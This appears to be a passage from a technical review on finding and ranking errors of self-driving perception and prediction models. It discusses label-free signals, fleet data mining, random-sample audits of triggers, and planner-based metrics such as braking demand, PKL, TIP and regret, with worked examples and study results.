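Counts of such events have the same weakness. Tesla's *Article 39* reports 74 to 84 percent fewer automatic emergency-braking activations with its supervised self-driving software than in manually driven Teslas. The difference may well reflect smoother driving. But a car doesn't brake for a hazard it fails to detect, so a low count alone doesn't show that its perception is good.

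### Signals from a single detector

Some methods need only the detector and one image. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) runs a detector on several altered copies of an image and measures how well the resulting boxes agree. On KITTI and Open Images, a large photo collection, the score reached over 90 percent congruence with three measures that require labels. However, if the detector misses a cyclist in every copy, the score does not reveal the error because the copies still agree.

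Another approach is to train a monitor to recognise from a detector's internal activity when it has missed an object. *LFA* (2026) does this for camera images and *TRIM* (2026) for sequences of lidar scans. The monitors work on unlabelled data but need labelled misses for training. *LFA* labels a frame as an error if the detector missed any object in it, so the label partly depends on how crowded the frame is. If a detector has an independent 5 percent chance of missing each object, it will miss at least one in 64 percent of frames with 20 objects.

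### Letting the user define a hard image

None of these signals lets an engineer ask for a particular kind of error. Ayers, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Based Hard-Image Retrieval for Object Detection at Test Time*, address this. The team, at the British company Five AI, gives the example that a missed pedestrian close to the car deserves more attention than a missed car in the distance. Their method accepts any definition of hardness that a program can compute from a detector's output and a set of labels, and invents the labels:

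1. Run the detector and keep all its boxes, including those with very low confidence scores.
2. Treat each score as the probability that the object is real, and keep or discard the box at random with that probability. The kept boxes serve as pretend labels.
3. Compare the detector's normal output, which contains only the boxes above its minimum score, with the pretend labels, and compute the hardness.
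4. Repeat with new random draws and take the average.

With ŷ for the normal output, ỹ⁽ⁿ⁾ for the n-th set of pretend labels, q for the user's definition and N for the number of draws (10 in the experiments), the estimate is

hardness = (1/N) · Σₙ q(ŷ, ỹ⁽ⁿ⁾).

Suppose the minimum score is 0.5 and the detector returns three well-separated boxes with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The first two are in the normal output and have chances of 0.1 and 0.4 of being false alarms. The third is left out and has a 0.3 chance of being a missed object. Over many draws, the estimate approaches 0.5 false alarms and 0.3 misses. If the user weights each miss by its size, and the third box covers a tenth of the image, the hardness is 0.03.

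The team tested nine definitions, which combined three measures (the number of errors, errors weighted by size, and errors weighted by overlap with correctly detected objects) with three error types (misses, false alarms, and both together). They didn't test distance from the car, for which size is only a rough substitute. They used two detectors on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and two on nuImages, a set of driving images whose classes they reduced to pedestrians and vehicles.

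To score a ranking, they divided each image's true hardness by log₂(rank + 1), added the results, and divided the sum by the sum for the best possible ranking. For one of the nuImages detectors, the table compares the method with ranking by entropy, a measure of the detector's overall uncertainty.

| Definition of hardness | Entropy | Ayers and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Number of misses | 0.89 | 0.89 |
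| Misses weighted by size | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Misses weighted by overlap | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| False alarms weighted by size | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The new method was no better than entropy at counting misses. It helped most when size mattered, because entropy gives the same ranking whatever the user asks for.

A high score on this measure can be misleading. For size-weighted errors of both kinds on COCO, entropy scored 0.81 with one detector, but Ayers and colleagues describe its ranking as barely better than random. Their own method scored 0.90. On nuImages, they also measured how often each method ranked a hard image above an easy one. For size-weighted misses, their method did this 78 percent of the time and entropy 74 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

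The method works best when the scores are accurate probabilities. The detectors were overconfident in most score ranges, but boxes with higher scores were more often correct, which may be enough for ranking. If the detector produces no box for a pedestrian, not even a low-scoring one, that pedestrian adds nothing to the image's hardness.

### What developers say they do

Motional's 2022 post is one of the fuller accounts of how a company mines its driving data. An offline perception system labels the fleet's logs automatically, and programs use those labels to compute hundreds of attributes for each moment, such as a vehicle's lane and its distance from Motional's car. The attributes also include objects that the car missed and large differences between the paths it predicted and those in the offline labels. Engineers can then search a database for, say, missed pedestrians or cars cutting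 in. Motional says this helps when the fleet enters a new city, such as Santa Monica, where it met many more pedestrians carrying surfboards.

Three years later, Motional engineer Bing-Jui Ho wrote in *Technical Speaking* (Ho, 2025) that hand-written attributes and rules are slow to write, become fragile as they accumulate, and discard information that nobody thought to define. With Motional's newer tool, Omnitag, an engineer supplies a few examples, and the tool searches for similar moments using embeddings of video, lidar and other data. This makes it easier to search for more cases of an unusual failure once someone has found one.

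Waymo uses a model called the Critic to look for poor driving in its logs. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic examines the millions of miles the fleet drives each week, and feedback from riders and communities also helps identify problems.

Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes Meteor, a system that finds a failure, proposes a cause, searches for similar scenes and checks whether the failure recurs there. This resembles the procedure for confirming a failure mode, although the post doesn't say whether Meteor tests its proposed causes on data it has not already searched.

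Wayve's plans are known mainly from a job advertisement, *Vice President, AI Data*, which asks for ways to find rare and surprising scenarios using embeddings, semantic search and selection by models. NVIDIA, which sells simulation technology, puts less emphasis on recorded driving. Its *Into the Omniverse* argues that real-world data "doesn't scale", whereas Waymo says there is no substitute for fully autonomous miles.

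These accounts are the companies' own descriptions of what they do, and the patent application shows only what its inventors wanted to protect. None of these sources includes the share of alarms that are real errors or the share of real errors that trigger an alarm. The published experiments measure the first of these shares, but on older detectors and much smaller datasets.

### Errors that leave no signal

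All the substitutes for labels depend on some sign of the error, such as a disagreement between frames, cameras or models, or a driver braking. If the detector misses a person in a wheelchair in every frame from both cameras, the lidar and offline models also miss the person, and nobody has to brake, these methods can't distinguish the recording from one of an empty pavement. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't find an object that the detector never detects.

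Their counts suggest how large this blind spot may be. On KITTI, the temporal cue flagged 1,335 misses by RRC and the stereo cue flagged 1,509, with 493 in common. The temporal cue therefore flagged 33 percent of the misses that the stereo cue flagged. If the cues were independent and every flag were correct, it would also have flagged about 33 percent of all misses. That implies about 4,100 misses in total, of which the two cues together found more than half. But the F1 scores suggested that they found only about a fifth. Both estimates are rough, but one would expect a gap in this direction if many cars left no signal in either cue.

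Adding another model helps less if it resembles the first. Penquitt and colleagues studied KITTI's pedestrian labels and found that the boxes proposed by detectors limited how many missing labels any method could find. Waymo says that without a strong Critic its driving model risks "grading its own homework", but the two derive from the same foundation model and could share some weaknesses. Reports from riders and other road users don't have this problem, although people report only what they notice.

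### Auditing a trigger with a random sample

To measure what a trigger misses, a team has to label some recordings on which it didn't fire. Suppose a fleet records 1,000,000 short clips, and the detector misses a nearby pedestrian in 10,000 of them. A trigger fires on 5,000 clips, and reviewers confirm a miss in 4,000. Then

precision = 4,000 / 5,000 = 80 percent,

recall = 4,000 / 10,000 = 40 percent.

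Reviewing the alarms reveals the precision, but the team doesn't know that there are 10,000 misses, so it can't yet calculate the recall. It therefore picks 2,000 of the 995,000 unflagged clips at random and labels them fully. If it finds 12 with a missed pedestrian, it can estimate the number among all the unflagged clips as

12 / 2,000 × 995,000 ≈ 5,970,

which gives a recall of 4,000 / 9,970, or 40 percent. With only 12 finds, the 95 percent interval for the recall runs from about 28 to 56 percent. That is imprecise, but it rules out the belief that the trigger catches nearly everything.

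If the sample of n clips contained no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 2,000 clips, that is 0.15 percent, or nearly 1,500 undetected misses in the fleet's recordings.

Elluswamy says that a random draw from Tesla's fleet is mostly "boring highway driving" and makes a poor evaluation set. An audit can include more of the interesting clips and still be valid. For example, the team might sample city streets at ten times the rate of motorways, then give each city clip a tenth of the weight of a motorway clip when estimating the total. But the team can't choose clips by the signals it is auditing and treat the result as a random sample.

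The labellers should work from the raw recording, including later frames and every sensor, without seeing the detector's output. Even then they will miss some objects, so an audit tends to overstate a trigger's recall. For example, a company's auditors missed a motorcycle that Kang and colleagues found in lidar data.

Random samples also can't measure the rarest failures. Sharma, Tideman and colleagues put the required safety level at around one failure per 10 million to 100 million hours of driving in *Nvidia Halos Safety Evaluation Framework Tech Brief*. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would need 1,000 days to cover 10 million hours, and no team could label all of that. An audit can measure how often a detector misses pedestrians, because those misses are far more common than serious failures of the whole car.

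Engineers can also learn from the individual clips that an audit finds. If five of the 12 show people partly hidden by parked vans, an engineer can write a new trigger or search query for such scenes. The engineer then needs a new random sample to measure the improved trigger.

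## Do the largest errors matter for how the car drives?

A large prediction error can matter less to the driving than a small one. A model can be 12 metres wrong about a car that is driving away without affecting what the self-driving car does, but if it is 1 metre wrong about a pedestrian at the kerb, the self-driving car may fail to brake. The effect also depends on the planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, so a tester can't judge it from the size of the error alone.

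### Two errors and a simple planner

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 10 metres per second. Its planner brakes if another road user will be within 1.4 metres of the middle of the car's path when the car gets there, and otherwise keeps the same speed.

The first error concerns a car 40 metres ahead, moving away at 15 metres per second. The model predicts that the car will keep this speed for four seconds, but the car accelerates and ends up 12 metres beyond the predicted position. The self-driving car covers 40 metres in that time and doesn't catch up in either case, so the error doesn't change its plan.

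In the second error, a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 20 metres ahead of the car, 1.7 metres from the middle of its path. The model predicts that the pedestrian will stay there, but the pedestrian steps 1 metre into the road. The planner keeps the car at the same speed, though it would have braked if the prediction had been correct.

The cost depends on how soon the model corrects itself. With v for the car's speed, R for the distance to the pedestrian and t for the car's reaction time, the constant braking needed to stop in time is

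a = v² / (2(R − v·t)).

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car must brake at 2.9 metres per second squared if it starts to respond at 20 metres. At 10 metres it must brake at 7.1, which is emergency braking, and at 5 metres it must brake at 25, more than twice what tyres can usually deliver. A ranking by final displacement error (FDE) would still put the harmless error first, because its FDE is 12 metres and the dangerous error's is 1 metre.

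### Scoring errors by the braking they demand

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use this kind of calculation to rank a detector's errors without running a planner. They score a missed object by the hardest braking the car would have needed while the detector was missing it. For a false alarm, or phantom, they multiply the average braking it required by the time it lasted. One phantom that required mild braking of 1.46 metres per second squared for 12 seconds scored 17.5 metres per second, while another that required 6.4 metres per second squared for only 1.5 seconds scored 9.5 metres per second.

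In tests of three detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below the team's thresholds for a critical error. The scores also changed how two of the systems compared on nuScenes cars. AB3DMOT produced fewer phantoms than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and required about 50 percent more braking in total.

The list of critical errors also contains many harmless ones. The program first checks whether the self-driving car and the object could collide, but it does not take lanes into account. About 90 percent of the missed cars that it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the self-driving car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for screening errors, not for certifying that a car is safe.

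### Comparing the plan from detections with the plan from true objects

A more direct method is to run a planner twice, once with the detector's output and once with the labels, and measure how much the plan changes. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) introduced a measure based on this idea, called planning KL-divergence (PKL).

Their planner is a neural network that receives a map and the boxes of nearby objects over the last two seconds. It divides the area around the car into squares of 0.3 metres and gives each square a probability of containing the car at each quarter-second of the next four seconds. They trained it on the true boxes and about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from nuScenes. With p for the probabilities it gives when it receives the true objects and q for those it gives when it receives the detections,

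PKL = Σₜ Σₓ pₜ(x) · log [pₜ(x) / qₜ(x)],

where x runs over the squares and t over the time steps. If the detections are perfect, p and q are identical and PKL is zero.

In a simplified example, the planner has two options at a single time step. Given the true objects, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to "continue" and 0.1 to "stop". A phantom car straight ahead swaps these probabilities, which gives a PKL of 1.76. A phantom in a car park changes them only to 0.88 and 0.12, which gives a PKL of 0.002. AP would treat the two phantoms alike if the detector gave them the same confidence.

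The team used PKL to mine the errors of MEGVII, then a leading detector. In the worst-ranked scene, a false detection directly in front of the car made the truck ahead seem to be reversing, and the planner predicted that the car would stop. In the best-ranked scene, MEGVII detected several pedestrians who weren't there, but this made no difference because the car was waiting at a traffic light.

In an online survey, Philion and colleagues asked people which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous. They chose 75 scenes for which PKL ranked the two sets differently from the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines AP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. Of the 730 responses, 79 percent matched PKL's ranking. However, the errors were artificial, and some comments suggested that people had misunderstood the task.

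PKL also assumes that other road users won't react to the car during those four seconds. Its planner imitates ordinary drivers, so it may respond to an error differently from the planner in the car being tested.

### When a changed plan is harmless

A large change of plan can do little harm. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives the example of a car that makes a wide detour around a traffic cone that isn't there. In another case, an error shifts the car's path only slightly, but the car hits a real cone. PKL could rank the detour as worse because it measures how much the plan changes.

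Their alternative, called TIP, uses the values that the planner itself assigns to its options. With a* for the best action given the true objects, a for another action, and U for the expected value of an action, the effect of an error is

Δ = [U(a*) − U(a)] with the detections − [U(a*) − U(a)] with the true objects,

and the score is the lowest Δ over all the alternatives. Suppose the planner values hitting a cone at −10, braking hard at −5 and driving on freely at 0. The real cone is off to the side, so driving on beats braking by 5. If the detector places the cone in front of the car, braking beats driving on by 5, and the score is −10.

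Ten drivers compared 258 pairs of scenes with real detection errors. The pairs were chosen because the metrics disagreed about which scene was worse. The drivers agreed with TIP's ranking over PKL's 61 percent of the time, and over NDS's 82 percent of the time. TIP's advantage over PKL is modest, and TIP requires access to the values inside the planner.

### Regret

PKL and TIP measure detection errors. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) looks for prediction errors that made a vehicle drive badly. It finds them using the regret of the vehicle's decisions, which is how much better the vehicle could have done if it had known what other road users would do.

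The vehicle first drives, and a program records what everyone did. For each moment when the planner chose a plan, the program scores all the candidate plans again, using the others' actual movements in place of the predictions. With R(a) for the score of plan a and â for the plan that the vehicle followed,

regret = maxₐ R(a) − R(â).

If a model mispredicts a distant car but the chosen plan is still the best one in hindsight, the regret is zero.

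The team found that these scores were hard to compare between scenes. In one, the vehicle wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would move off, changed lanes and crashed. In another, it swerved hard to avoid traffic at a junction. The regrets were 11.4 and 11.7, so the crash ranked slightly lower. They therefore converted the scores to probabilities,

P(a) = e^R(a) / Σ_b e^R(b),

where b runs over all the candidate plans, and defined a generalised regret as the highest probability minus that of the plan the vehicle followed. For example, three plans with scores of 0, −1 and −3 have probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Choosing the worst gives a regret of 0.67. On this measure, the crash scored 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

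A drawback of the conversion is that the generalised regret depends on how many good candidates the planner considered. If ten plans are equally good, none can have a probability above 0.1, so the regret can't exceed 0.1 even if the vehicle chose an eleventh plan that caused a crash.

Regret can be computed for planners that have no explicit scores, because the probabilities can come from the planner itself. In a test on a small wheeled robot that shared a space with a pedestrian, regret was 0.31 when a wrong prediction led to a collision, 0.05 when a wrong prediction made no difference, and 0.08 when the prediction was right.

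### Mining and retraining with regret

Nakamura and colleagues ran 96 simulated driving scenes of 20 seconds each, starting from situations in nuScenes. They listed the 20 worst scenes by average displacement error (ADE) and the 20 worst by each of two versions of regret. Only 7 of the 20 scenes on the ADE list were also on the regret lists, when chance would give about 4. One scene had a high ADE because the model kept predicting that a faraway vehicle would change lanes. The two regret lists shared 19 of their 20 scenes, so the conversion to probabilities hardly affected which scenes were selected.

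The team then held out 20 scenes for testing and trained the prediction model further on different selections from the other 76. The collision cost in the table is the sum of the planner's penalties for collisions. ADE is in metres. The ADE values are from the best of three training runs, while the collision costs after retraining are averages over all three.

| Scenes used for retraining | ADE, high-regret test scenes | Collision cost, high-regret test scenes | Collision cost, low-regret test scenes |
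|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 10.83 | 0.41 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 0.386 | 7.49 | 0.67 |
| 20 at random | 0.366 | 7.21 | 0.50 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 0.333 | 3.76 | 0.40 |
| All 76 | 0.326 | 1.18 | 0.49 |

Retraining on the high-regret scenes cut the collision cost on similar scenes by 65 percent. Retraining on random scenes cut it by 33 percent, so about half of the gain had little to do with regret. Because the original model had learned from real traffic, any simulated scenes would have helped it adapt to the simulator. The remaining difference is large, but it was measured on only three high-regret test scenes. The comparison also included no scenes chosen by ADE, so it doesn't show that mining by regret works better than mining by prediction error.

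On the high-regret scenes, the five models rank in the same order by ADE and by collision cost, but small differences in ADE correspond to large differences in collision cost. The last two models differ by 2 percent in ADE and by a factor of three in collision cost. On the low-regret scenes, the models with lower ADE didn't consistently have fewer or milder collisions.

Regret can also be inaccurate because the program calculates it as if other road users would have moved the same way had the vehicle followed a different plan. A driver who braked because the vehicle cut in would probably not have braked otherwise.

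### Does a lower displacement error mean better driving?

Several teams have compared displacement error with driving performance in simulation. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) connected eight prediction models to two planners in SUMMIT, a simulator of crowded traffic, and scored the driving on safety, speed and comfort. One planner, RVO, plans only a short time ahead, and the other, DESPOT, allows for uncertainty and for how others will react.

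The models' ADE on recorded data had no significant relation to driving performance with the RVO planner. With the DESPOT planner, larger errors tended to go with better driving. Tran and colleagues then measured ADE while each model was helping to drive, and lower errors went with better driving. This is because a prediction influences what the car does, and other drivers respond to that. If a model wrongly predicts that others will give way, the car may pull out and create situations that the recording doesn't contain. The team attributes 77 percent of the mismatch with RVO and 70 percent with DESPOT to this effect.

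Computation speed also affected driving, and an error list doesn't record how late a prediction arrived. When the simulation ran in real time with DESPOT, the model that assumes constant velocity needed 0.001 seconds and scored 0.753, while LaneGCN, a neural network that uses the map, needed 0.024 seconds and scored 0.637. With the simulation slowed 30-fold, their scores were closer, at 0.761 and 0.742.

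Tran and colleagues compared models with one another, but to judge error mining, a tester needs to know whether the car drives worst in the scenes with the largest errors. Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on this in *Measuring What Matters*. They combined three neural prediction models (MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer) with a Frenet planner, which plans relative to the line of the road, and simulated 9,059 scenarios from nuScenes with the planner steering the car. Driving performance again combined safety, comfort and efficiency.

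They also propose a new score, ED-Eva, which values accuracy in simple scenes and a wide spread of predicted paths in critical ones:

score = P_c · GAD − (1 − P_c) · ADE.

P_c is the probability that the scene is critical, estimated by a network trained on scenes from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. GAD measures the area the predicted paths spread over. If the spread has standard deviations of 2 metres in one direction and 0.5 metres in the other, GAD is their product, 1.0. With an ADE of 1.5 metres, the score is 0.75 when P_c is 0.9 and −1.25 when P_c is 0.1.

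The table shows how each score correlates with driving performance. The team reversed the sign of the errors, so a useful score should have a positive correlation.

| Score | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| FDE, sign reversed | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Spread alone (GAD) | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| ED-Eva | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

Scenes with larger ADE tended to have better driving scores, the opposite of what one would expect, though the correlations were modest. Fast, free-flowing traffic may explain this, because it produces large errors in metres but also lets the car make good progress. Larger errors did go with higher efficiency. ADE had almost no relation to collisions, with correlations of at most 0.12 in absolute value.

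ED-Eva correlates with driving performance in the expected direction for all three models, but it accounts for only 3 to 7 percent of the variation. It also gives better scores to more spread-out predictions, even when the predicted paths are implausible. The study is stronger evidence against ranking scenes by ADE than for replacing ADE with ED-Eva.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that earlier work found no reliable relation between planners' ADE or FDE and their driving scores. But a simple product of scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and making progress ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as closed-loop tests did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. So comparing plans with a recording can be informative if the measure reflects what matters in driving.

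### Where ordinary detection scores do well

The evidence on detectors is more favourable to conventional measures. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 lidar detectors in turn into the same driving system and drove 36 routes in CARLA. NDS correlated with the driving score at 0.85, and AP at 0.81. The team also tested a planner-centric measure, the distance between the plan made from detections and the plan made from true objects. It correlated slightly less closely with the driving score, at 0.78 for the average distance and 0.70 for the distance at the end.

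These differences are too small to settle which measure is best, because the study tested only 16 detectors, two from each of eight designs. Schreier and colleagues also used only one planner and didn't test PKL or TIP. But their results show that a team choosing between detectors can learn a lot from AP, which took about four minutes to compute, while the driving test took three days.

This is consistent with the finding that most individual errors are harmless, because a detector that misses fewer cars overall will usually also miss fewer of those that matter. But AP doesn't help a tester rank one detector's errors, because it doesn't identify which of 3,000 missed cars was in the way.

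### What the planner can hide

How much an error matters depends on the planner. Li and Yang removed a stationary obstacle from the input of two planners driving at 14 metres per second. One limited its braking for comfort and needed about 30 metres to stop, while the other braked harder and needed about 20. For the gentler planner, a miss at 30 metres received the worst TIP score. A miss at 20 metres mattered less because the car would have hit the obstacle even if the detector had found it. This ranking would mislead an engineer working on the detector, since missing an obstacle at 20 metres is, if anything, the more serious fault.

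A cautious planner can also compensate for a detector's fault. Suppose a detector regularly fails to detect pedestrians at crossings until they are 10 metres away, and the planner approaches every crossing at 5 metres per second. The braking formula gives a required deceleration of only 1.5 metres per second squared, so the late detections rank low. If the team later raises the approach speed to 10 metres per second, the required deceleration rises to 7.1 metres per second squared, and the same fault becomes dangerous even though the detector hasn't changed.

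Planners can even drive worse with better predictions. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) gave several planners the true future movements of nearby road users in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives. The planners' driving scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Usual predictions | Perfect predictions | No predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
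| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 93.80 | 41.07 |
| DIPP | 73.35 | 74.19 | 49.58 |
| DTPP | 64.54 | 53.65 | 51.09 |

PDM-Closed normally assumes that everyone else keeps a constant velocity. Replacing that crude prediction with a perfect one raised its score by only 1 point, and perfect predictions lowered DTPP's score by 11 points. In one scene from a related test, DTPP hit a pedestrian when it had perfect predictions but not when it used its own inaccurate ones. Predictions still matter, since all three planners did much worse without them, but these planners made little use of greater accuracy.

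The larger gain came from changing the planner. Distelzweig and colleagues raised PDM-Closed's score from 42 to 64 on a harder set of scenes by giving it more candidate plans, including lane changes. An error about a car in the next lane may start to matter once the planner can change lanes.

Simulators also distort the results. In the regret experiment, the prediction model's ADE was at least 60 percent higher in simulation than on nuScenes because the simulated drivers behaved differently from real ones. Some of the mined failures may therefore be rare on real roads.

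### Which ranking to use

To debug a detector or a prediction model, an engineer should rank errors by the component's own measure. This ranking doesn't change when another team adjusts the planner, and it includes errors that the planner currently compensates for. The engineer can then use each error's effect on driving to help decide what to fix first. Braking demand is a quick-to-compute measure of that effect, if the program also checks whether the object is in the car's lane or about to enter it. PKL or TIP can take the rest of the scene into account, but their scores can't be compared across planners.

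To judge the whole vehicle, a tester should let it drive in simulation or on the road and rank the scenes by collisions, near misses and regret. Ranking them by ADE is a poor substitute. In the off-road tests by Nye and colleagues, too, good motion predictions didn't always lead to good driving. The tester should record the planner and simulator versions with every result, and rank the scenes again when either changes.

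To find which component caused a bad drive, the tester can replay the scene with true objects in place of the detections, and then with true future movements in place of the predictions. If the car drives well after the first replacement, the detector probably contributed to the failure. If it still drives badly after both, the planner is more likely the cause. These conclusions need some caution, because DTPP's results suggest that a planner tuned to imperfect predictions may fail when it receives perfect ones.
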